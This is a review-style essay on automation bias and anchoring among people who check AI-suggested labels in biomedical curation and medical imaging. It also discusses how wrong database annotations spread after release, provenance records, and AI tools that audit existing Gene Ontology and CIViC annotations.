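Reviewers seem most likely to accept a wrong suggestion when they expect it to be correct. In one experiment, a system that was usually correct gave radiologists some wrong answers, and even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right. Most of the evidence comes from medical staff and paid online workers, because studies of database curators have been small and have rarely counted the errors that curators accepted.

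### Two ways a filled-in label can mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error: commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

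Suppose a model proposes two target genes from a microRNA paper. One is wrong, and the model has left out a third gene that the researchers tested. A curator makes a commission error by approving the wrong gene and an omission error by not adding the missing one.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. An anchored curator may read the evidence carefully but still change the model's answer too little. For example, a model might label the RNA-processing protein SLBP with "DNA replication". The curator sees that the evidence is too weak and changes the label to "regulation of DNA replication". Without the suggestion, the same curator might have chosen an RNA term. Persuading curators to read more of the paper should reduce automation bias, but it may reduce anchoring less.

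### Pathologists who changed right answers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Over half of the experts had more than 15 years' experience. They judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

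The AI system reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side without AI help moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the expert corrected a wrong judgement after seeing a good AI estimate.

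The 7% understates how often a wrong suggestion misleads an expert, because the 560 judgements include those where the AI system was right. For example, if the system was wrong about five of the 20 images, and every expert had judged those five correctly alone, wrong advice would have overturned 38 of 140 correct judgements, or 27%. However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

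To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each expert's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI system's. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55, and the AI system's 0.44. If the formula's constant term is left out, an expert who had said 20% alone and then saw 40% would end up at about 29%, on the other side of the line. Giving a good adviser this much weight is reasonable, but the experts also moved, by a smaller amount, towards inaccurate estimates.

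More experienced experts relied less on the AI system, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experts who were more confident during the assisted round relied on it more. Sending only low-confidence reviews to a second curator could therefore miss errors, because the AI's suggestion may itself have made the first curator confident.

The AI system's estimate had a weight of 0.48 when there was a ten-second countdown, which curators don't face, and still had a weight of 0.41 without one. The nature of the task is probably a bigger difference from curation. Nobody can count the cells in an image at a glance, but a curator can often find a sentence that settles the question. I therefore expect weaker anchoring on plain facts, such as which gene the researchers mutated, than on judgement calls, such as how specific a GO term the evidence supports.

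### Effort, pay and attitudes to AI

Checking a figure against a table is closer to what curators do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables and decided whether the suggested figure for each was right.

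The researchers varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and some could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with wrong suggestions.

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference, but having to supply a correct figure made participants reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was similar with the requirement (68%) and without it (66%). The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

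Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on the subject. Those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. Rejecting more suggestions improved their accuracy partly because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If 90% of the suggestions in a curator's queue were right, the same readiness to reject would discard more correct annotations and catch fewer errors.

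The kind of error made the largest difference to how often participants caught it. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the definitions to recognise, even though the definitions were printed on every screen. Professional curators know their rules far better than these participants did, so they would presumably catch more. Still, they probably notice a wrong gene identifier more easily than a GO term that breaks an annotation guideline.

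Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results can't show how many of these errors came from automation bias and how many would have occurred without suggestions.

### Five reviewers and one suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include people who worked without suggestions. They recruited 410 online workers (their conference abstract says 350) to label excerpts from community conversations, for example with a speaker's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt. The workers who were given a language model's suggestions saw them either as text or as labels already highlighted.

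The suggestions didn't save time. In the main dataset, people working alone averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while those given suggestions averaged 66 to 91 seconds, though they also had to rate the suggestions. People given suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but their results on questions that tested basic understanding did not change significantly.

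Their labels, however, moved a long way towards the model's. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that people also chose:

| How many of the five people chose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The figure for all five people was highest, at 38%, with the highlighted labels. Use of one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from four to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text.

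This shift also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A database could overestimate a model's accuracy in the same way if it tests the model on annotations that curators approved with that model's help.

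The labels were subjective and the workers weren't experts, so the shift towards GPT-4 doesn't prove that they accepted wrong answers. The result probably applies best to cases where a paper supports several GO terms and experienced curators would choose different ones. It is weaker evidence of whether a curator would approve a plainly false statement.

### When the right answer is usually there

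In the experiment most like curation, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, 2021) asked 18 people with clinical training, 14 of them still medical students, to find medical terms in doctors' notes and match them to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The task resembles choosing a GO term for a finding in a paper.

In the first stage, participants highlighted a phrase, and some of them then saw ten suggested labels. They could choose one or search for another. When the software couldn't find the right label for a difficult phrase, participants noticed and searched for it themselves 82 to 85% of the time. They did about as well on these phrases as people who had no suggestions.

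For one group, the researchers also removed the right label from some lists where the software would normally have included it. These participants searched only 73% of the time. They recorded the right label for an average of 53% of the affected phrases, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right label was "echocardiogram". They seem to have learned which phrases the software could handle and checked those less carefully.

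In the second stage, the software filled in some labels before participants started. Participants still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more reluctant to remove labels from phrases that should have had none, and they added fewer labels of their own. In a survey afterwards, they said they had been thorough. Those who had done better without the pre-filled labels were no less affected. This suggests that curators who start from a mostly completed form may omit annotations without noticing.

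*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
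| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap includes any help radiologists got from the right suggestions, so it doesn't measure harm alone. The experiment also had no group that started with wrong suggestions, so the run of ten right ones may not have caused the effect. Beck and colleagues did compare starting with right and wrong suggestions, but they used only three suggestions and found no difference.

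Neither experiment closely resembles a curator's routine work. A model that is wrong 2% of the time averages 49 right labels for every wrong one, and a curator may review such labels for months. Curators could become less careful, but they could also learn where the model tends to fail, as Levy and colleagues' participants did. Errors would then be hardest to catch in the types of paper that the model normally handles well.

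### Pre-filled labels in biomedical text

The few studies of pre-filled labels in biomedical text have mostly measured speed or overall quality. In *Egas*, Campos, Lourenço and colleagues (2014) tested a curation tool with four expert curators, who looked for interactions between proteins in PubMed abstracts. Each curator received 25 abstracts with automatic annotations and 25 without.

Three of the four curators worked 1.5 to 4 times as fast with the automatic annotations. But Campos and colleagues observed that curators tended to accept these annotations, or change them only slightly, "without thorough analysis and reflection". This is the most direct evidence about curators, though the paper doesn't report how many wrong annotations they accepted.

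Other projects suggest that people can review pre-filled labels without a large loss of quality. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021), two annotators marked personal details in pathology reports. Pre-filled marks made them faster and had little effect on quality, although according to the paper, a poor tool could lower quality.

*Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning for Deidentifying Free-Text Data* (2023) reports that, in a similar task, people missed 1.1% of personal details with pre-filled marks, down from 2.4% without them, while the share of marks that were wrong rose from 0.15% to 0.42%. This was a good trade for patient privacy, where a missed name is worse than an unnecessary mark. It would be less attractive for a database, because programs can copy a wrong annotation but not a missing one.

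Reviewers also reject many suggestions. According to *MedLexSp* (2023), a program marked 56,343 medical terms in Spanish texts, and reviewers' revisions reduced the number by 17%. Without knowing how many marks were wrong, we can't tell what share of the errors they caught.

### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have curators record their own answer before they see the suggestion, but none of these experiments compared that with showing the suggestion at once. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI system's. They still moved towards the system's estimates, but they may not have remembered their own.

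Recording a reviewer's first answer also shows where the suggestion changed their mind. In the pathology experiment, experts crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI system in 67 of 560 judgements (12%). Rechecking those 67 would have covered all 38 cases in which wrong advice overturned a right answer.

A curator who annotates the whole paper before seeing the AI's suggestion saves no time. Database staff could instead hide the suggestion for a random sample of papers and compare those annotations with the rest. They could also ask curators to record only the main experiment and the gene before seeing the suggestion, although nobody seems to have tested whether this is enough.

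### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. If two curators each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. If the same suggestions mislead them both, as many as 20% could get past both.

Schroeder and colleagues found that even five people who saw the same suggestions converged on them. High agreement between reviewers who all saw the model's answer is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Ideally, the second reviewer should see neither the model's suggestion nor the first reviewer's decision.

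A small study of education research found a similar pattern. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked six analysts to list the topics in school improvement plans. The two who worked without AI listed 15 topics, while two who saw a language model's list of eight also listed eight. The other two, who saw the list with a warning about anchoring, listed 11. All six then met and agreed on 13 topics, including five that were missing from the model's list. The discussion seems to have restored what the model left out, but it included the two analysts who had worked without AI, and a meeting of only anchored reviewers might not have worked as well.

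Databases can reserve second reviews for doubtful cases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) describes a system for marking damage in retinal images. Two clinicians must review every flagged case. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured how often clinicians confirm the system's false marks.

### Planting known errors

Wood and colleagues recommend deliberately altered data as one way to test AI-assisted curation systems. Planting known errors in a curator's queue measures the catch rate and might also keep the curator alert by making errors less rare, but the evidence for this second effect is poor.

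Beck and colleagues showed participants three wrong suggestions at the start, but this did not improve later performance. They propose spreading such items through the task in future studies to see whether people notice them. Levy and colleagues trained their participants on suggestions with about the same share of errors as the real task and gave feedback after each exercise. Participants still accepted poor substitutes when the right label was unexpectedly missing.

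Planted errors might work better if curators soon learned which ones they had missed. The software would have to remove every planted error before release, or the check would add errors to the database.

### Requiring the supporting sentence

A reviewer who has to point to the supporting sentence can't approve a label without looking at the paper. This requirement should reduce the kind of automation bias where people don't check at all. It helps less when the sentence appears in the paper but doesn't justify the label.

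Reviewers can accept wrong suggestions even when the evidence is on the screen. In Beck and colleagues' study, the source table appeared next to every suggestion. Participants caught most of the errors that a direct comparison could reveal but missed most of those that depended on the definitions. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the screen showed the cells that the AI system had detected and examples to explain its reasoning, but the experts still anchored on its estimates. Neither study tested the same task without the evidence, so the displays may have helped somewhat.

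It probably also matters who finds the sentence. If the model supplies it, the curator may anchor on the model's choice of evidence as well as its label.

Any extra work should be the same for approvals and rejections. If a curator must explain each rejection but can approve with one click, approving is easier, and Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer suggestions when rejection takes more effort. A database could require a sentence for each approval and a short reason for each rejection. Alternatively, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge whether suggestions are right and another group correct the rejected ones.

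### Warnings, bonuses and workload

Warning reviewers about anchoring doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In the second part of Akter and colleagues' study, analysts matched topics to new documents. They agreed with the language model 55% of the time when they worked alone, 73% when they saw its suggestions, and 71% when they also received a warning about anchoring. They worked fastest with the warning, but they did those documents last, when they had more practice. With only six analysts, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the warning.

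Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated didn't help much either. Participants in Schroeder and colleagues' study rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were labelled, and accepted them at similarly high rates. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment also failed, but it was worth only £0.75 and most participants had no chance of winning it.

Limiting workload could plausibly help, but the evidence is mixed. In the pathology experiment, wrong advice overturned a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. A countdown is also a poor stand-in for a long queue, which might tire a curator over several hours. Beck and colleagues' participants checked only ten tables, too few to show much about fatigue.

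In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on the suggestions they judged correctly and the same on those they got wrong, so databases may not be able to identify careless reviews by timing them.

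## How is a wrong annotation contained after release?

Some wrong annotations get past every reviewer. A database can usually withdraw them from its own records, along with anything its programs derived from them, but it has little control over copies elsewhere. How far a withdrawal reaches depends mostly on provenance, because curators can recheck only the annotations they can trace back to the mistake.

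### From a report to a correction

Anyone who uses GO can ask for a review of its annotations. According to GO Wiki's *Annotation Review Request*, the requester opens a ticket to describe the problem and lists the annotations in a shared spreadsheet, with a suggested fix for each if possible. The requester assigns a curator from each group that has annotations on the list. GO gives high priority to requests that involve badly wrong annotations or a major revision of the vocabulary.

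Before applying a suggested fix, the curators go back to the original paper and decide whether they agree. They then mark each annotation as changed, removed, or checked and left as it was. This guards against false alarms, which were common in Keseler and colleagues' study.

Curators did a much larger review when GO retired terms such as "methylated histone binding". Cells attach small chemical groups to histones, and these terms recorded that a protein binds to a modified histone, but not what it does there. GO replaced them with terms for "writers", which add the groups, "erasers", which remove them, and "readers", which recognise them. Curators couldn't tell from the old term alone which new one was right, so they reviewed over 2,000 annotations by hand, as *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports. If each annotation took the five to ten minutes that GOFlowLLM's reviewers spent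 on each paper, the review would take 170 to 330 hours.

Most of those annotations were presumably vague rather than false. GO also removes annotations when new experiments contradict them, but its overall totals don't show how often. The number of experimentally supported annotations rose from 996,903 in November 2022 to 1,135,364 in July 2025, but that increase is the number added minus the number removed. Curators may also have removed some annotations only because a guideline changed.

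Someone also has to notice the error. This is easiest when a journal has retracted the paper behind the annotation. Wood and colleagues describe a monitor at Europe PMC that tracks retractions and that a database's own software can query. But later research often overturns a finding without any retraction. Wood and colleagues call for better ways to identify annotations based on such findings, retire them, and stop them from coming back.

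### Following the copies

Suppose a curator withdraws a kinase label that rested on a misread paper. By then the label may have reached several other places:

| Where the label went | What removes it | Why it may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins that a program labels by rule or family tree | Curators correct the rule or tree, and the program runs again | Nobody notices that the rule depended on the withdrawn label |
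| A similar protein in GenBank | The original submitter edits the record | The submitter has moved on, or never learns of the correction |
| Another database | Its staff import the data again | They keep using an old version |
| A trained model | Developers retrain it without the label | Retraining costs money, and nobody knows which outputs the label affected |
| A past release or a downloaded file | Nothing | Researchers need old releases to reproduce analyses |

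GO handles the first case fairly well because it reruns its automatic annotation programs for every release. It has less influence over the others. The GO Consortium warns outside developers to take data only from GO itself, since third-party copies may be out of date. Text copied from other databases can also go out of date, as Xenbase's summary of WHR1 did.

If every annotation listed its direct sources, a program could trace the copies. Suppose annotation A is based on an experiment, a program copied B from A, and another program copied C from B. When a curator withdraws A, the tracing program can flag B and C. It shouldn't delete them automatically, because a separate experiment may support B, in which case C may also be right.

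The tracing program also has to check that each chain ends in an experiment, not just that a source remains. Otherwise, two records that cite each other would both seem supported after the evidence for both was gone.

### What provenance has to record

Pop and colleagues argue that when a computer infers an annotation, the record should note this and also identify the data behind the inference, so that database staff can invalidate the result if some of the data turn out to be wrong. They also want the record to include the software and data versions and an estimate of confidence.

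Tracing which annotations depend on a wrong one is straightforward when a program copies a label from one protein to another. It is much harder with a neural network, because millions of training examples may have influenced each prediction. Pop and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how to measure the influence of a single example. If UniProt found 1,000 wrong names in ProtNLM's training data, it couldn't simply look up which of the model's names depended on them. But if it had recorded which version of the model produced each name, its staff could recheck or withdraw all the names from the affected version.

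Databases also need to record curators' decisions. When Bouzinier and Etin tested AI-drafted annotations of genetics papers, they logged every change and ruling the reviewer made. If a reviewer has misunderstood a rule, database staff can use a log like this to find the other decisions that the misunderstanding affected.

Many older annotations have no record of where their text came from. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, point out that UniProt entries often don't show when text came from another entry, so a reader may be unable to trace it. They tried to reconstruct this history by tracking identical sentences across entries. For example, if a curator deletes a sentence from the entry where it first appeared, the copies left in other entries are worth checking.

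*On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases* reports that about 91% of the sentences in Swiss-Prot occur more than once, and that fewer than 1% of those in TrEMBL are unique. A correction to one entry may therefore apply to many others, though repetition isn't a fault in itself. Tracking copies by matching sentences will miss any that someone has reworded or converted into a GO term.

Goudey and colleagues propose a broader search that would use links between records in different databases to detect errors and perhaps correct them. The gaps they found in GenBank's source information would hinder this search.

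The stated provenance can also be false, because databases rely on submitters to say whether data came from an experiment or a computer. Pop and colleagues say that no available tool can identify computer-generated data. They also know of no practical system that records which studies used which version of a dataset, so a biologist who has published a result based on an annotation that is later withdrawn is unlikely to learn of the withdrawal.

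### Leaving out doubtful annotations

Users can filter out suspect annotations without waiting for a database to withdraw them. They can restrict a UniProt search to reviewed entries, or drop all computer-inferred GO annotations (code IEA). They can also use the reference field to remove one program's output and keep the rest.

Strict filters, however, leave many genes without annotations. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that 68% of human protein-coding genes have GO annotations based on direct experiments, while the annotations that curators infer from family trees cover 82%. A user who accepts only direct experiments gets no GO annotations for almost a third of these genes. The share is larger in less-studied organisms.

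Evidence codes also don't rate the quality of annotations. The GO Consortium says that the codes have no hierarchy, and tells developers who test their predictions against GO not to leave out any valid code. The exception is RCA, "inferred from reviewed computational analysis". GO is retiring this code because too many of its annotations were false positives, despite the word "reviewed" in its name, and tells users to omit any that remain. Users can remove these annotations in one step because they all have the same code.

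Evidence codes don't reliably show whether AI was involved. When a curator approves an annotation that a language model extracted from a paper, GO treats it as an ordinary experimental annotation. The code correctly shows that an experiment supports the annotation, but not that a model proposed it. Curators would need a separate AI label, with the model's name and version, to find the affected annotations if they later learned that reviewers had missed GOFlowLLM's mistakes with qRT-PCR.

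Wood and colleagues want databases to agree on a common way to flag AI output. Pop and colleagues praise InterPro for prominently labeling the protein family summaries that a language model wrote. But they say that many users ignore or don't understand provenance information, especially when they feed data into large analyses. Even a clear label doesn't help in those analyses unless the users' software reads it.

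### Five recommendations

Pop and colleagues, all Fellows of the International Society for Computational Biology, addressed their 2025 recommendations to funders and to computational biologists in general:

1. Teach biologists and data scientists how errors arise and spread, with hands-on training in machine learning and data analysis.
2. Treat the study of error propagation as serious research, and measure how many errors the major databases contain.
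3. Improve provenance. Funders should require data management plans that cover computer-generated data.
4. Pay for the work of updating and correcting public databases.
5. Hold the field accountable by agreeing on measures of data quality and meeting regularly to review progress.

They acknowledge that the groups behind the main databases already do most of this, so the recommendations are more useful as a case for funding and training than as new instructions for curators. The second recommendation would fill an important gap, since curators who don't know their database's error rate can't tell whether corrections are keeping up with new mistakes. None of the five specifies how a database should notify people who have copied a wrong annotation.

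Pop and colleagues also say that existing standards don't adequately cover the reuse of computer-generated data, which needs standard measures of confidence. A score of 0.9 from ProtNLM may not mean the same as 0.9 from DeepECtransformer, so a user can't apply a single cutoff to both.

### Using AI to audit old annotations

AI systems can also look for errors that are already in a database. *Using Agentic AI to Review GO Standard Annotations* (2025), a presentation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a system called ai-gene-review. Its AI agents go through all of a gene's existing GO annotations, search the literature and databases such as UniProt, and can write short programs to analyse the gene's sequence. They recommend one of six actions and give their reasons. The examples in this table are illustrations, not results from the system:

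| Action | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT | Keep as a core function | BLVRB as a flavin reductase |
| KEEP_AS_NON_CORE | Keep as valid but peripheral | An enzyme's minor activity on a second substrate |
| MODIFY | Use a better term | A specific microRNA mechanism that the paper didn't establish |
| MARK_AS_OVER_ANNOTATED | Too generic, or based on indirect evidence | SLBP in DNA replication |
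| REMOVE | Not enough evidence | WHR1 as a kinase |
| NEW | Add a missing annotation | WHR1 in DNA repair |

In early tests on genes from humans, yeast, bacteria and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), the system found annotations that needed an expert's attention. The presentation's abstract gives no error rate, and ai4curation's *ai-gene-review* listing calls the project a demonstration. Its stated limits include occasional hallucinations and difficulty with functions that belong to only one isoform (one of several versions of a protein that cells can make from the same gene). *Agents for Everyone* (2026), a paper about workshops on AI agents for curators, also names hallucinations as a major worry in the field.

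A curator should check a REMOVE recommendation especially carefully. An agent may have missed evidence, and removing a true annotation could also remove correct annotations that programs derived from it.

Better evidence comes from CIViC, the cancer mutation database, where people wrote most of the claims. Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, trained a small language model to judge whether passages from a paper support a claim, refute it, or do neither. Another program picked the five most relevant passages from the paper that each claim cited. In tests, this combination was right up to 85% of the time.

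The researchers ran the model three times on each of 1,431 CIViC claims and flagged a claim if any of the three answers disagreed with the database. They then checked a random sample by hand:

| | Claims checked | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 4 | 28.6% |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 | 3.9% |
| Total | 90 | 7 | 7.8% |

Reisle and colleagues estimate that curators could find 57% of the errors by reading only the flagged claims, which are about 16% of all claims. This estimate is based on just seven errors, four of which were in flagged claims, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 84%.

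An expert also reviewed all 278 flagged claims and could check 245 of them against the paper's text. Of these, 91 (37%) were real problems, although CIViC had already rejected 25 of them and had revisions pending for some others. The expert therefore checked fewer than three claims for each real problem, compared with about eight disagreements per curator error in the Gemma study.

This larger check gives a second estimate of the share of errors that the model found. If 3.9% of the 1,153 unflagged claims are wrong, the model missed about 45 errors and flagged roughly two-thirds of the total. The two-thirds estimate is still uncertain, with a plausible range of about 42% to 85%, because the unflagged sample contained only three errors.

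Of the 66 problem claims that CIViC hadn't already rejected, 16 contained ordinary human errors, such as naming colorectal cancer instead of melanoma. Another 29 were too broad or too narrow, and 17 needed a feature that CIViC introduced in January 2023 to let curators record a combination of mutations. Curators had entered over 85% of the database before then, so some of these 17 claims may have followed the rules at the time, in which case no check before release could have caught the problem.

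Reisle and colleagues sent the flagged claims to CIViC's curators, who made corrections. The model's explanations were too unreliable for the curators to depend on. Two Llama models, including the one that flagged the claims, gave explanations that experts found helpful and free of major errors only 39 to 45% of the time. Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 met that standard 84% of the time, but it was less accurate at judging the claims.

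### Who corrects Affinage?

Research groups can now publish AI annotations for a whole genome without going through a curated database. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) describe records for 19,293 human genes, all but three of the known protein-coding genes. For each gene, a program collects abstracts, mostly from PubMed. One language model extracts the findings supported by direct experiments, and a second writes the record from those findings alone. The run cost about $2,500.

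Nobody could have read all the records closely at that price, so most of the checking was automatic. One program used ten rules to find signs of a problem, such as a description of the wrong gene. It flagged 206 records, most often because they cited a paper the models hadn't been given. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman say this check doesn't measure whether a record is correct.

A language model from another developer then compared 97,111 claims with the abstracts and marked about 2% as unsupported or contradicted. Nobody checked these 2,000 or so claims by hand. The researchers did check the flagged claims for a test set of 100 genes, chosen to include many difficult cases. They found that one of the 388 claims (0.26%) was wrong.

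This rate is low, but it excludes any errors that the checking model failed to flag, so the 2% is an upper limit on the error rate only if the model flagged every error. Both figures measure only agreement with the abstracts, so a claim can count as correct even if the full paper or later research contradicts it.

The checking model also chose Affinage's description over UniProt's in 99.1% of the comparisons it decided. However, it was told to choose the description better supported by the abstracts Affinage had collected. UniProt's curators may have used other papers, so the result is weak evidence of which description is more accurate.

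Affinage has a way to add new findings, but how it corrects errors is less clear. When the software updates the collection, it searches for new papers and rewrites only the records of genes that have some. A mistake about a gene with no new papers would therefore remain. A retraction would trigger a rewrite only if the search counted the notice as a new paper. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman don't describe a team of curators or a procedure for reporting errors, so the two of them would presumably have to make corrections themselves.

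Unlike curators at an ordinary database, they can respond to a systematic mistake by changing the models' instructions and running the whole genome again for a few thousand dollars. But a language model can give a different answer each time, so a new run could introduce errors into records that were correct.

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman designed the records for other software to use, including AI agents and models that predict what genes do. The instructions put all uncertainty in a separate field, so the main description of each gene expresses no doubt. Users need a separate request to get each gene's results from the ten-rule check. A program that copies only the description leaves out both the uncertainty and the check results, and it will miss any later correction unless it fetches the record again.
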